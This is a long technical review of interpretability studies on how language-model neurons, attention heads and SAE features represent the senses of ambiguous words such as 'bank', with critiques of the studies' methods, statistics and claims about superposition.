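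Ablation can have much clearer effects when the target is a broader property. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories, 1.1% of the 458,752 in its model, and disabled them on 200 test samples per category. This changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons matched in number at each layer. However, the effect may not be specific to grammar, because a badly damaged model would also produce words of the wrong kind. Comparing the effects on two senses of a word guards against this problem, since general damage should affect both.

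A neuron's information about a word's sense has to come from the context, so researchers can also intervene earlier, on the attention heads that bring it in. In two Pythia models, Rivière and Trott zeroed the heads that attended most reliably to the disambiguating word. This made the models' representations worse at predicting people's judgments of how related two uses of a word are. In the larger model, with 410 million parameters, the decline was concentrated in the early layers. As a control, they zeroed heads from the same part of the model whose attention to the disambiguating word had not increased as the model learned to disambiguate.

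### Editing one sense without the other

If shared neurons spread changes from one sense to the other, leaving them out of an edit should protect the other sense. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with ROME, a method that changes a model's prediction through a small, targeted edit to an MLP weight matrix. They edited the prediction for one sense and measured how much the other sense changed.

| Neurons that the edit could change | Selectivity of the edit |
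|---|---|
| Sense-selective only | 0.540 |
| All | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind only | 0.512 |

The gain from restricting the edit to selective neurons averaged 0.021 and peaked at 0.046 in layer 7. It was statistically significant (p = 0.002), which shows that it was consistent but not that it was large. Edits restricted to blind neurons were only 0.007 less selective than ordinary edits. We would expect a bigger drop if blind neurons spread edits indiscriminately across senses, as Ait Hou and Hwa conclude. The comparison also needs a random subset of the same size as the selective group, because editing fewer neurons may do less damage elsewhere, whichever neurons are chosen.

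### Copying a representation from one sentence to another

Scott and colleagues used activation patching on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each ambiguous word they took two sentences, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They copied the residual-stream vector at the target token from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The table shows the results for homonyms, with a range where the two directions of copying differed.

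| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

Scott and colleagues combine these figures with their earlier finding that the two uses of a word are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer, while the predictions keep diverging. The larger models showed the same pattern as GPT-2, apart from a rise in Qwen's last layer. The median cosine distance went from 0.48 to 0.55 and back to 0.48 in Llama, and from 0.38 to 0.63 to 0.42 in Qwen. They argue that the late vectors still contain the distinction between the senses, in a form that cosine distance largely misses, and that patching proves this.

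The late-layer results prove much less than this, because they follow almost automatically from how a transformer works. A model's prediction at a token depends only on the final residual vector at that token. Replacing that whole vector therefore replaces the prediction, whether the new vector comes from a different sentence with the same sense of "bank" or from a sentence about a dog. Scott and colleagues must have measured the prediction at the replaced token, because a vector replaced after the last attention layer cannot affect any other token. If they had measured it further along in the sentence, the effect would have dropped to zero at the end of the network instead of reaching 95%.

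The middle layers are more informative because later attention layers can still bring in the original context and shift the prediction back. About three-quarters of the top tokens still follow the copied vector, which suggests that most of the relevant context has already reached the target token. In the early layers, the copying may have had no effect at all, since two sentences could share up to 40% of their top tokens and still qualify as a pair.

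Even in the middle layers, the vector contains much more than the word's sense. "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight" differ in the part of speech of "book", which alone is enough to change which words can follow. Swapping vectors between two sentences that use the word in the same sense but in different contexts would show how much of the effect is unrelated to ambiguity.

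### Where the target word stands

One of Scott and colleagues' example pairs would not work for this test. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", so the vectors at "bank" are identical too, and swapping them changes nothing. This does not invalidate the patching results, because the pair is not in their list of patching sentences. The "bank" pair in that list has "steep" and "local" before the target word.

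The list for measuring distances includes pairs that are identical up to and including the target word. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" passed the selection for all three models, as did a similar pair for "cast". The distance at the target is zero in every layer for both pairs. Two pairs out of more than 150 hardly affect the average, but the selection should have excluded them because it required the next-token predictions to differ, and they cannot differ at the target in these pairs. Scott and colleagues must have checked the predictions at another token, at least for these pairs. Some patching pairs also have only a weak clue before the target, as in "The blue pen writes very smoothly" and "The large pen holds many pigs".

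### What the word-order control adds

Scott and colleagues compared homonyms in Llama with a control of reordered sentences, such as the pair about the cat and the mouse. The homonyms were further apart at every layer, so word order alone cannot account for the size of the distance between them.

| Median cosine distance in Llama | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
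| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

Like the homonyms, the reordered words moved apart in the middle layers and then closer together. Their distance fell by 15% from the middle to the late layers, compared with 12% for homonyms. Since "cat" means the same thing in both sentences, the late decline seems to be a general property of Llama's representations rather than a feature of how it handles ambiguity. Scott and colleagues drew the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first results. This mild form of circular selection makes the differences between the layer groups look more certain than they are.

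### Ratings that do not match the vectors

Scott and colleagues suggest that their finding explains a puzzle from *Lost in Disambiguation*, a 2024 paper by Capone, Auriemma and colleagues. Capone, Auriemma and colleagues asked three chat models to rate how similarly two sentences used the same word, and compared the answers with human ratings for 236 pairs. They also measured the cosine similarity between the models' vectors for the word in the two sentences, taken from the last layers.

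| Model | Model's ratings and human ratings | Cosine similarity and human ratings | Model's ratings and cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The figures are rank correlations for the last layer. The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings, but the models' vectors did not correlate with either set of ratings. If Scott and colleagues are right, the vectors for different senses have moved back together by the late layers, even though the model still distinguishes the senses.

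Vectors moving closer together is not enough to produce a correlation near zero. If every distance shrank by a quarter, the order of the pairs and the rank correlation would stay the same. The late layers would have to scramble the order, making some pairs with different meanings more similar than pairs with the same meaning. Scott and colleagues did not test whether this happens, but they could by correlating the distances at each layer with human ratings.

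Another explanation is at least as plausible. Capone and colleagues had the models repeat both sentences before rating them, and took the vectors from the repetition so that each vector could reflect the whole sentence. At that point the model is about to copy the next word, so its late vectors may mainly encode that word, which has little to do with how similar the two meanings are. This explanation fits Scott and colleagues' broader point that late vectors are used for prediction, without assuming that the model treats ambiguous words specially.

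### Patching neurons instead of whole vectors

Scott and colleagues measured and patched the residual stream, so their results cannot show which MLP neurons distinguish two senses, or whether any shared neuron matters. To find out, a researcher would have to copy only the activations of a chosen set of neurons $S$ from sentence A into sentence B. Let $m$ be the log-probability of a continuation that fits the sense in A minus that of one that fits the sense in B. The effect of the set is then

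$$E(S)=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_B}{m_A-m_B}$$

The ratio is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if the patched model behaves as it does in sentence A. Both continuations must be possible in both sentences. $m_A$ and $m_B$ must also be clearly different, or the ratio becomes unstable.

This test works for neurons that distinguish senses, but not for a shared neuron with the same activation in both sentences, because replacing an activation of 3 with another 3 has no effect. To test shared neurons, we can patch between different words. For example, we can copy the activations of the shared "bank" neurons from a sentence with "lender" into one with "bank". If these neurons carry the word form, the model should become less likely to repeat "bank" later in the text but should still treat the topic as money. If its preference between money and river continuations also changes, the neurons carry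 some of the meaning.

### Creating ambiguous words on purpose

Natural words make these tests difficult because their senses differ in frequency and topic, and their synonyms are inexact. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, 2026) avoided some of these problems by inventing ambiguous words and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on text that contained them. For example, they created an artificial homonym by replacing both "structure" and "marmelade" with "structalade" in a collection of recipes. They also combined words with similar meanings, such as "mango" and "papaya", which they replaced with "papango". This word is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because it leaves open which fruit it refers to.

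In half of their modified texts, Regneri and colleagues replaced only 50% of the occurrences of the original words, so these remained as synonyms of the invented ones. To test disambiguation, they used models trained on these texts and compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with one that ended in "like the other marmelade". If the model disambiguates "structalade", its representation at the end of the second sentence should be closer to that of a sentence about marmelade than its representation at the end of the neutral sentence is.

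The artificial homonyms shifted in this way, mainly in the middle layers, but the underspecified words did not. Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model has to resolve the meaning of an ambiguous word but can leave that of an underspecified one open. They also give a simpler explanation, that "papango" is already very close to "mango", so its representation has little room to move closer. The result for homonyms is ambiguous too. The second sentence contains the word "marmelade", so the representation at the end of the sentence may reflect that word directly, without any change in how the model interprets "structalade".

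Regneri and colleagues found that the first weight matrix of the MLP layers used more dimensions as the researchers added invented words, mostly in the middle layers. The increase was significant for the recipes but not for a collection of children's stories, and they treat the result as preliminary. The experiment did not measure individual neurons.

Their models would still be very well suited to studying neuron overlap. The researcher knows the sense of every "structalade", because it replaced a known word, and "marmelade" is almost an exact synonym. Training a model took less than an hour on one graphics card. One could measure how many neurons "structalade" shares between its senses, ablate them, and check whether the model loses the form, one meaning or both. Because the researcher altered the training text, one could also vary how often each meaning occurs and see whether the shared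 neurons change.

### A protocol for word senses

A convincing test of selective and shared neurons in an existing model would go roughly as follows:

1. Divide each sense's sentences into a selection set and a test set, keeping sentences from the same document together. Use at least 30 sentences per sense in the selection set, to keep down the number of neurons that look selective by chance.
2. Choose the selective and shared neurons on the selection set only, and fix the number of neurons before looking at the test set.
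3. Draw at least 100 random groups. Match each to the chosen group by layer, number of neurons and the size of the change that the ablation makes to the layer's output.
4. Ablate each group at the target token in all layers at once, first with averages over ordinary text and then with averages from the word's other sense.
5. Measure the predictions after the target for both senses, and for unrelated sentences to detect general damage. Report the change for the target sense minus the change for the other sense, with its sign, so that random effects can cancel out.
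6. Repeat the ablation with larger groups, for instance 50, 200 and 1,000 neurons. If the effect appears only with the larger groups, the sense is probably spread out or the model has backups.
7. Compare the chosen group with the whole range of random groups, and resample words, not sentence pairs, to get the confidence interval.

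## Whether shared neurons show that unrelated concepts are packed together

Suppose a neuron is active at "bank" in both the lending and the riverside sense, and ablating it worsens the model's predictions in both kinds of sentence. According to Ait Hou and Hwa, standard measures of polysemanticity treat this as a sign of superposition. The reasoning is that the neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, which the network must have packed together because it has more concepts than neurons.

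But the neuron may be responding to the written word, to an idea the senses share, to grammar (for example, any singular noun after "the"), or to nearly every word.

Even a neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts is only evidence of polysemanticity, which can arise without superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that superposition is a claim about a whole layer. Looking at one neuron therefore can't establish it.

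Ait Hou and Hwa suggest that much of this kind of overlap comes from a shared word form, but the example they use to introduce this explanation doesn't fit it. Their example is a neuron that is active at both "lender" and "riverside". These words have no form in common, so this is one of the few cases that a simple detector for the word "bank" can't explain.

### How much the word form explains

Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. For the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the neuron shared a word form. They note that this holds only for sentences with polysemous words. The 57% should also be compared with a baseline, because their dataset contains many same-word pairs by design. If it comes from the cross-sense and unrelated pairs, which are equally numerous, the figure for a neuron active at every word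 would be 50%. If it comes from all four kinds of pair, that figure would be 60%.

They also propose a correction to the polysemanticity score $P_j$ of neuron $j$:

$$P_j^{\text{adj}}=P_j-R\,\bar P\,F_j$$

$F_j$ is 1 if the neuron is a form detector and 0 otherwise, $\bar P$ is the average score in the layer, and $R$ is the layer's lexical contribution ratio. In GPT-2, the correction removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and from 10.4% on average across all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 best form detectors of each word.

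Even after the correction for word form, about nine in ten flagged neurons are still labeled as superposition. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's overview, which describes most shared neurons as encoding word form and only a small remainder as superposition. Word form may well explain more than a tenth of the cases, but the correction doesn't show this. The remaining neurons aren't necessarily in superposition either, because the correction doesn't account for grammar or for neurons that are active almost everywhere.

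### Whether the strongest feature follows the sense

SAEs are supposed to untangle concepts that share neurons, so their features should follow word senses better than neurons do. Minegishi and colleagues built a test for this called PS-Eval. It uses 1,112 WiC pairs, of which half are same-sense and half cross-sense. For both sentences of a pair, they pass GPT-2's activations at the target word through an SAE and note which single feature is strongest. Ideally this feature stays the same when the sense does and changes when the sense changes. Each pair has one of four outcomes:

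| | Same-sense pair | Cross-sense pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest feature | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of cross-sense pairs with different strongest features. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activity reaches the highest possible specificity, so high specificity alone doesn't show that an SAE separates senses.

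This is because two features chosen at random from the standard SAE's 24,576 would almost never match, and probably wouldn't for any of the 1,112 pairs. Every cross-sense pair would then count as a true negative, and every same-sense pair as a false negative. The table compares random choice with an SAE that has the same strongest feature at every word.

| Strongest feature | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 score |
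|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always the same | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Follows the sense exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minegishi and colleagues recommend accuracy or the F1 score as safer measures. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of matching features that come from same-sense pairs. Only accuracy is safe here, because both useless SAEs score 0.50 on it, while an SAE that ignores the input scores 0.67 on F1.

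This affects their conclusions about where the model separates senses. In layer 4 of GPT-2, SAEs trained on the attention output had much higher specificity than those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream, but a lower F1 score. They conclude that attention helps distinguish the senses. It probably does, since attention brings in the context, but features that change from sentence to sentence for any reason would also produce high specificity and low F1. Such features could also explain their finding that specificity improves from about layer 6, where the SAEs also reconstruct the activations less accurately. Accuracy by layer and component would settle both questions.

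Their result for dictionary size doesn't have this problem because it uses accuracy. As they increased the number of features from 8 to 128 times the width of GPT-2's residual stream, accuracy rose until about 64 times, or 49,000 features, then levelled off. They trained the SAEs on WiC text by default, so accuracy may be lower for SAEs trained on ordinary text.

Minegishi and colleagues also looked at which words the strongest features promote. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, these included "flight" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle", which was on the astronaut list too. The feature for the gap may therefore still partly represent the astronaut sense, or the word itself. PS-Eval can't detect such mixtures because it records only which feature is strongest. They acknowledge that the strongest feature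 may not even concern the word's meaning.

### Sense-blind features

Ait Hou and Hwa looked at all the active features instead of just the strongest. They used ready-made SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream and counted a feature as sense-blind for a word if it fired for both senses and had a sense selectivity below 0.5. The table gives the average number of active features per word and the share that were sense-blind, for dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

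| Layer | Active, 32k | Sense-blind, 32k | Active, 128k | Sense-blind, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

In Pythia-410M, with 65,000 features, the share was 19% to 36%. These shares are approximate because about ten sentences per sense are too few to tell reliably whether a feature is blind.

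Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs don't resolve the problem, even with four times as many features. If these features mixed unrelated concepts because the dictionary was too small, a larger dictionary should have separated the concepts. A feature for the word "bank", however, should remain in a larger dictionary, because the word's identity is part of the activations that the SAE has to reconstruct. The nearly constant share is therefore evidence against packing in the SAE, but it is as consistent with grammar and general-purpose features as with word form.

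Their main example is feature 5132 in layer 8 of the smaller SAE. It is sense-blind for 232 of the study's words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia, a website of automatically generated feature descriptions, labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa reject this label because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and conclude that it encodes lexical form.

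They are right about the label, but a feature that fires at "foot", "church" and 230 other words doesn't identify any one of those words. A detector for a word form should fire at one word, or at a few close variants. This looks like a dense feature, which fires on a large share of text regardless of the word.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the feature fires at random on 47.5% of inputs. With ten sentences per sense, it has a 78% chance of firing in more than 30% of the sentences for a given sense, and a 61% chance of doing so for both. About 72% of units with no sense difference would have a selectivity below 0.5. Random firing would therefore make the feature count as sense-blind for about 180 of the 407 words, or up to 280 if it only has to pass the 30% threshold for one sense. The reported 232 is in the middle of this range.

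Feature 5132 may still carry useful information about something other than the word, such as its position or the type of text. But it is a poor example of a word-form feature, and it is unclear how many other sense-blind features are like it. When Ait Hou and Hwa looked for form detectors, they tested whether their neurons were specific to one word. The same test would separate sense-blind features that detect particular words from those that fire at most words.

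### What a random network produces

Another check is to train an SAE on a transformer whose trained weights have been replaced with random ones. Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which of the marked tokens had activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every token a new random input each time it occurred.

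In trained models, the features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result for random networks makes sense because a random network still receives the same vector for "bank" each time the word appears and passes some version of it on.

An SAE trained on a random network could therefore have a feature that fires at "bank" in both senses, although the network has learned neither. For this reason, the number of sense-blind features found in a trained network should be compared with the number found in a random one. If the random network had just as many, the features would mostly reflect repeated input, and only an excess in the trained network would need to be explained by training. The comparison is also useful for neurons, because a polysemantic neuron in a random network can't be the result of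 learning to pack concepts efficiently.

### Reading a neuron by its input or by its output

In late 2026, several researchers argued that describing neurons by the text that activates them had exaggerated how much they mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

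The "John" neuron shows how the two readings differ. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention "John", although the neuron promotes that name for both the password cracker and the Gospel.

The shared name doesn't make the two facts related, though. Anyone editing the model's knowledge of the Bible would still have to be careful with this neuron.

The 1% figure also includes only cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron that contributed to the concept of lending in one sentence and riversides in another might not be counted, because each sentence would use only one of the concepts. Comparing the senses of "bank" would require looking at the same neuron's contribution in both sentences.

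The 1% figure also depends on the tool used to read the output, which can be wrong. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which averages a model's Jacobians (matrices of derivatives that describe how small changes in a layer affect later activity) over many token positions. This gives one linear map per layer, which translates a vector into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. If the original lens misses some of the weaker concepts in an output vector, the 1% is too low.

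Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, interpret neurons from their weights, without running the model on any text. They project a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. In neurons that encode one coherent concept, a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero, so the distribution of scores has heavy tails, or high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of the weights that increase the kurtosis.

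High kurtosis alone doesn't prove that a neuron has only one concept. If 20 of 50,000 tokens have the same high score and the rest score zero, the kurtosis is about 2,500. If a second, unrelated group of 20 tokens has the same high score, the kurtosis drops to about 1,250, still far above the 3 of a normal distribution. One has to read the top tokens to find out whether "loan" and "credit" appear next to "shore" and "river".

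One vector may not even represent one concept. In Hewitt (2026), *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a single learned vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron also adds one fixed vector at varying strengths, so if its activation were 2 for the river sense of "bank" and 6 for the financial sense, the vector could in principle have different effects in the two sentences. Hewitt trained the vector to have different effects at different strengths, so the experiment shows that a model can process one direction in several ways, but not that this happens with ordinary neurons. The possibility is still a reason to test a neuron's effect at the activations it actually has for each sense.

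### Do most neurons have one main job?

The strongest claim comes from Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is strongly positive for lending and strongly negative for riversides would count as two poles with one job each, even though it responds to two unrelated concepts. Counting poles separately makes sense for gated layers, but it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons have one main job.

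Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had combined unrelated things.

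If word senses work this way, the distinction between word form and packing becomes less clear. A neuron could begin by detecting "bank" and later come to respond to "lender" and "riverside" too. It would then fire for both meanings even without the word, just like a neuron with two packed concepts, even though "bank" originally linked them. This is speculation, since Cammarata's example isn't about word senses.

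Part of Cammarata's case comes from image models. Architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of a successor to InceptionV1 easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. Under superposition, the smaller networks should have had more arbitrary mixtures. The equivalent in a language model would be a small model that merges the related senses of "mouth" but keeps the two meanings of "bank" apart.

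In Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues classified each neuron by its role in the network. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant mode, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

It can be hard to tell whether two concepts are unrelated. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. The words have similar endings, and Colorado has tornadoes, so either form or meaning could connect them.

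Two circuit case studies in the paper examine how the model tells different meanings apart. To illustrate with an invented example, if one neuron is active for money and rivers, and another for money and music, a later neuron that activates only when both are active will respond only to money. Such a circuit would explain how a model can work with shared neurons, but it wouldn't rule out superposition, because a network in superposition also has to combine several neurons to recover a concept.

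Tigges and colleagues also tested their descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. This is an easy test for word senses. If a neuron fires only at the financial "bank", the description "the word bank" would still do very well, because random text seldom contains the word and almost never in the river sense. Sentences that use "bank" in the river sense would be a much harder comparison.

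### Support from circuits and capacity

Arora and colleagues had already found that individual neurons can work well for tracing how a model performs a task. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those 200 and keeping the rest removed nearly all of that preference.

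Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the MLP layer's outputs as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and needed about 100 times fewer units. A better method of estimating influence then closed the remaining gap to SAEs.

A circuit of only 200 neurons would be surprising if superposition spread every concept over a large part of the layer. But the experiment doesn't show that these neurons are used only for agreement. Each could also serve an unrelated function in other sentences, which a test on one task wouldn't reveal. The result is therefore stronger evidence against concepts being spread over many neurons than against neurons being shared.

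Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to expect little superposition in MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into components, also yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that count is right, the layers don't have to pack several components into one neuron.

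On this view, a neuron for lending could still respond weakly to riversides, because its input comes from the residual stream, where the directions for the two concepts may overlap slightly. The cause would be superposition in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. Neurons shared for this reason should appear mainly among weak activations, and the median rule counts many of those.

### Replies to the single-job view

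One of the first objections was about the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and argued that an explanation should still hold in unfamiliar situations. It suggested testing neurons on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and strings known to make models behave oddly.

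Only about 4% of the "bank" sentences in CoarseWSD-20's training portion use the river sense. If a neuron responded equally to the river and financial senses, and a researcher read its 25 strongest examples from text with this mix, there would be a 35% chance that none of them was about a river. The researcher would then describe it as a neuron for financial banks, missing the river sense. Using equal numbers of sentences for each sense avoids this problem.

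Cammarata accepts that the 90% estimate depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. The follow-up by inneratom-ai tested Goodfire's claim about sparsity on 23 models but did not test the 90% estimate, for which inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study. Until someone outside Goodfire has labelled a large random sample of neurons, the estimate is best treated as an informed impression.

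A neuron can be useful for detecting harmful text or steering a model and still respond to both senses of a word. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Telling the explanations apart for one neuron

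Replacing "bank" with "lender" and "shore" can distinguish a neuron that detects the word itself from one that responds to two concepts packed together. Activations at unrelated words are also needed to rule out a neuron that responds to grammar or is always active. The sentences should use the same context where possible, and the activation should have the same sign for both senses.

| Explanation | "lender" and "shore" | "doctor" and "chair" | "quickly" |
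|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Grammar, such as any noun | active | active | inactive |
| Active almost everywhere | active | active | active |
| Two packed concepts | active | inactive | inactive |

Testing a polysemous word also requires words for the idea its senses share. If a neuron that fires for both senses of "mouth" also fires for "opening" and "entrance", it probably responds to a shared meaning. If it fires for "lips" and "estuary" but not for "opening", it is more likely that unrelated concepts are packed together in the neuron.

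A second check is to ablate the neuron in each sentence separately and compare which predictions change. If the neuron promotes the same next word for both senses, it is like the "John" neuron and may serve one purpose in the model.

A neuron active at "lender" and "shore" but not at unrelated nouns could still have started as a detector for the word "bank". Checkpoints from the model's training can help test this. If the neuron fired at "bank" first and at "lender" and "shore" only later, the shared word probably linked the two senses. If it responded to "lender" and "shore" before it responded reliably to "bank", that explanation fails.

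With many neurons, a researcher could use a simpler test that needs no checkpoints. If concepts are packed together arbitrarily, lending should be no more likely to share neurons with riversides than with glaciers. The researcher could compare the overlap between "lender" and "shore", which are connected by the homonym "bank", with the overlap between "lender" and "glacier", and do the same for hundreds of homonyms, matching the replacement words for frequency and topic. If pairs connected by a homonym overlap more, the shared word has influenced which concepts ended up together.

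Showing that a shortage of neurons causes the overlap would require changing the number of neurons. Small models trained on invented homonyms such as "structalade" would suit this test, because researchers can train the same model several times with MLP layers of different widths. If the two meanings share fewer neurons as the layers get wider, after correction for chance, a shortage of neurons is a plausible cause. If only the neurons tied to the word itself remain shared at every width, packing explains little of the overlap.

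## Comparing similarity across many senses, and what similarity says about meaning

The measures described so far compare two senses or two words at a time. They can show that the financial "bank" shares more neurons with "lender" than with the river "bank", but not whether a model arranges hundreds of meanings the way people do. Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) for such questions, and use it to compare brain areas with one another, with computer models and with people's judgements.

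### From activations to a rank correlation

For word senses, the analysis goes as follows:

1. For each sense, average every neuron's activation over all the sentences that use the sense. This gives one vector per sense in each layer.
2. Compute the distance between every two vectors, for instance 1 minus their cosine, and enter it in a square table with one row and one column per sense.
3. Build a second table for the same senses from human relatedness ratings or from WordNet.
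4. Take the entries above the diagonal in both tables and compute their rank correlation. With $n$ senses there are $n(n-1)/2$ entries, so 40 senses give 780.
5. Shuffle the sense labels of one table thousands of times, moving each row together with its column, and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. An ordinary p-value would be wrong, because each sense contributes to many distances.

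*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls the table in step 2 a representational dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal is zero because each sense is at distance 0 from itself. Comparing two systems neuron by neuron requires knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing tables of distances removes this requirement. People's ratings of meanings also fit into this kind of table, even though they include no neuron data.

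The averages in step 1 still contain noise. On average, this noise increases the squared distance between two senses by the sum of each sense's variance divided by its number of sentences. With equal variances, a sense with 5 sentences adds three times as much to that distance as one with 15. Rare senses will look unusual for this reason alone unless every sense has the same number of sentences.

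Human ratings are the better source for the second table, but they take work to collect. The RAW-C ratings cover only pairs of uses of the same word, while a full table also needs ratings for pairs of different words, like the river bank and the wooden bat. Raters also disagree, so one rater's correlation with the average of the others roughly estimates how well a model could do.

WordNet is free but much coarser, and its Wu-Palmer similarity can be as low for two related senses of a word as for two unrelated ones.

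### When the shared word produces the correlation

The next table has invented values for four senses: the bank that lends money, the bank of a river, the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball. People rated relatedness from 0 to 4, and the last column is 4 minus their average rating.

| Pair | Same word | Neuron distance | Human distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bank, river bank | yes | 0.20 | 3.0 |
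| Animal bat, wooden bat | yes | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| River bank, animal bat | no | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| Money bank, wooden bat | no | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| River bank, wooden bat | no | 0.60 | 3.7 |
| Money bank, animal bat | no | 0.70 | 3.9 |

The rank correlation between the two distance columns is 0.71, but this agreement between the neurons and people comes entirely from the first two rows. Among the four pairs of different words, the correlation is exactly 0. The first two rows raise it because the neurons respond to the word form, and the raters gave slightly higher ratings when they saw the same word twice.

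To remove the effect of the word, we add a third table, $F$, with 0 for pairs that share a word and 1 for all others. If $N$ is the neuron table and $H$ the human one, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{NH\cdot F}=\frac{\rho_{NH}-\rho_{NF}\,\rho_{HF}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{NF}^2)(1-\rho_{HF}^2)}}$$

Both $N$ and $H$ have a rank correlation of 0.84 with $F$. The product of these correlations is 0.71, so the numerator is 0 and none of the apparent agreement remains.

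This problem arises even with unbiased raters, because most ambiguous words are polysemous, and the senses of a polysemous word are more related than the senses of two random words. Neuron overlap would therefore correlate with accurate ratings even in a model whose neurons respond only to spelling. Partialling out the word can also overcorrect, because it removes some similarity of meaning along with the similarity of form. Adding synonyms to the list helps, since "bank" and "lender" share a meaning without sharing a form.

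The size of the list also matters. Ait Hou and Hwa's 407 words have 814 senses, which make 330,891 pairs, and only 407 of these pairs share a word. With so few same-word pairs, neither word form nor anything else about the two senses of one word has much effect on the overall correlation. A high correlation would mostly show that "bank" is closer to "lender" than to "glacier". Anyone interested in ambiguous words should therefore also report the correlation over same-word pairs alone.

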